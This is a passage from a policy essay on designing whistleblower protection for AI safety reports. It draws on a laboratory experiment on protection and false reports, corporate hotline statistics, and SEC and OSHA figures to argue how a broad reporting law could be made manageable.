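| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who made a report when there was no misconduct | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who made a report when there was no misconduct | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
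| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection encouraged employees to report real misconduct, but prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports. When a less productive employee saw misconduct, the chance that the employee reported it and prosecutors investigated fell from roughly 71% to 63%. Employers broke the rule about as often as before.

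False reports only partly explain why prosecutors investigated less often when employees were protected. Two further versions of the game protected employees only if their report was investigated, and the second also required the investigation to confirm misconduct. The second rule cut false reports by less productive employees from 72% to 19%, with little effect on their true reports. The share of all reports that were true rose from 54% to 76%. Yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both versions, compared with 93% when employees had no protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have underestimated how reliable protected employees were.

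*Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of the study, concluded that false reports weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate and that stricter protection helped. A legislator who relied on that version might expect more from a strict rule than the later results support.

The drawbacks of protection also depended on the job market. In another pair of versions, the replacement was no more productive than the weaker employees, so employers had less reason to dismiss them. Protection again made prosecutors less responsive, but it roughly doubled the reporting of real misconduct. Employers with weaker employees broke the rule in 32% of rounds with protection, compared with 50% without it.

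The experiment compares different conditions for protection, not a law covering many subjects with a law covering few, so it does not directly support requiring a link to a specific hazard. Its prosecutors also could not triage reports, because every report looked the same. A real investigator can read the report, look at the test results and question the worker. Participants faced no penalty for false reports, whereas a real worker who invents an accusation risks her reputation and future jobs, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports outside the laboratory.

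### Workers who fear dismissal

The experiment supports the common worry that a worker who expects to lose his job may make a report to keep it. But requiring reports to concern a specific hazard is a poor defence against this, because a worker who invents a concern has good reason to study the law's definition and choose a subject it covers. An honest worker can only report what she has discovered, so a narrow law may exclude her more easily than a dishonest one.

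A dishonest worker would still have to persuade someone that he reasonably believed his story, which is easier for some subjects than for others. The claim that a model might escape control, for example, is harder to disprove than the claim that a door is locked. A law that protects only reports about catastrophes could even encourage him to exaggerate, because it would not protect a milder complaint.

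It is hard to tell from official statistics how common such claims are. OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 retaliation cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to figures that Mechtenberg and colleagues cite. But those cases were about whether workers were punished for their safety reports, and a worker can lose one even if her report was true.

### Company hotlines and personal disputes

Companies have long experience with broad reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required US public companies to set up internal channels for accounting concerns, but employees mostly use them to report other kinds of concerns. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. Only 0.7% of the reports were about accounting.

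Of the reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 15.7% alleged illegal or unethical business practices, 11.8% concerned the misuse of company property and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. A channel open to all subjects is likely to receive many complaints about managers and colleagues. Some are serious, but most don't need an engineer to investigate them.

Companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that among over 900 companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences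 grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Stubben and Welch found no sign that greater use of internal systems led to more reports to regulators.

They think that the reports help managers solve problems before anyone sues. That is plausible, but well-run companies may simply have both more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits. According to the 2018 summary, more profitable companies used their systems more, and companies with weaker governance used them less. Like the SEC's figures, the study measures the number of reports, not the breadth of legal protection. Still, it weakens the argument that a large number of reports, many of them about personal disputes, must leave a company worse off.

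### Making a broad law manageable

The hotline figures suggest that even crude triage can help. Suppose the 300 reports in the invented example had the same mix of subjects as the hotline reports. Without using any technical expertise, the office could send about 165 personnel complaints elsewhere and keep the other 135. If none of the nine grave reports was among the personnel complaints, choosing 60 of the remaining reports at random would find 4 grave problems on average, as many as under the narrow law.

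Sorting reports by subject can misdirect a safety concern that looks like a personal dispute. Cody Ziparo, the railroad conductor, called his company's hotline to complain about harassment by two supervisors. A clerk who read only the first line of his report might have sent it to the personnel department. Someone should therefore check each personnel complaint for a possible danger before passing it on.

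Agencies need experts to read technical reports. Analysts in NASA's aviation reporting system look for urgent hazards first, and an AI office could do the same if its staff knew enough to recognise them. LawAI argues that California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services need access to specialists who can assess catastrophic AI risks. It also points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Even if staff identified an urgent hazard, officials might be able to do little about it. Legislators who protect reports of lawful dangers should also decide who may act on those reports.

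Companies can sort many of the reports themselves if their internal channels accept any safety concern. A colleague who knows the model can often quickly resolve a concern that would take an outside office a week. The anonymous channel that California requires of large frontier developers already accepts honest but mistaken reports, although the state's danger clause may not protect the people who make them.

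A company could close that gap by promising not to punish anyone who uses the channel honestly, but a fired worker might struggle to enforce the promise. Legal protection for honest internal reports would be more reliable, and companies could still reject poor reports without breaking the law.

To protect trade secrets, the law should limit where a worker may take a report, as British law does, rather than which dangers she may report. But if the only protected route is a designated government office, an option LawAI raises, a worker whose report is ignored has no other protected way to raise it. The law would then need an exception for serious and imminent danger.

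Deliberately false reports deserve no protection, and a good-faith or reasonable-belief requirement already excludes them. The law should not go further and protect only reports that an investigation confirms, even though limiting protection this way sharply reduced false reports in the Hamburg experiment. Employees in the experiment knew whether their employers had broken the rule, and an investigation always revealed the truth at once. A tester who fears that a model could help someone make a weapon has no such certainty. If her company fixes the weakness because of her warning, nobody will ever learn whether the disaster would have happened. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend this limit either, partly because a real whistleblower could wait years for a court to confirm her claim.

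The SEC deals with persistent abuse separately, through a power to permanently bar someone from its award programme after three or more frivolous award claims. It barred five people in fiscal 2025. A safety office that pays no awards would need a different response, such as grouping one person's repeated reports and reading them together. It should be slow to block anyone completely, because somebody who has sent a hundred worthless reports may still notice a real danger.
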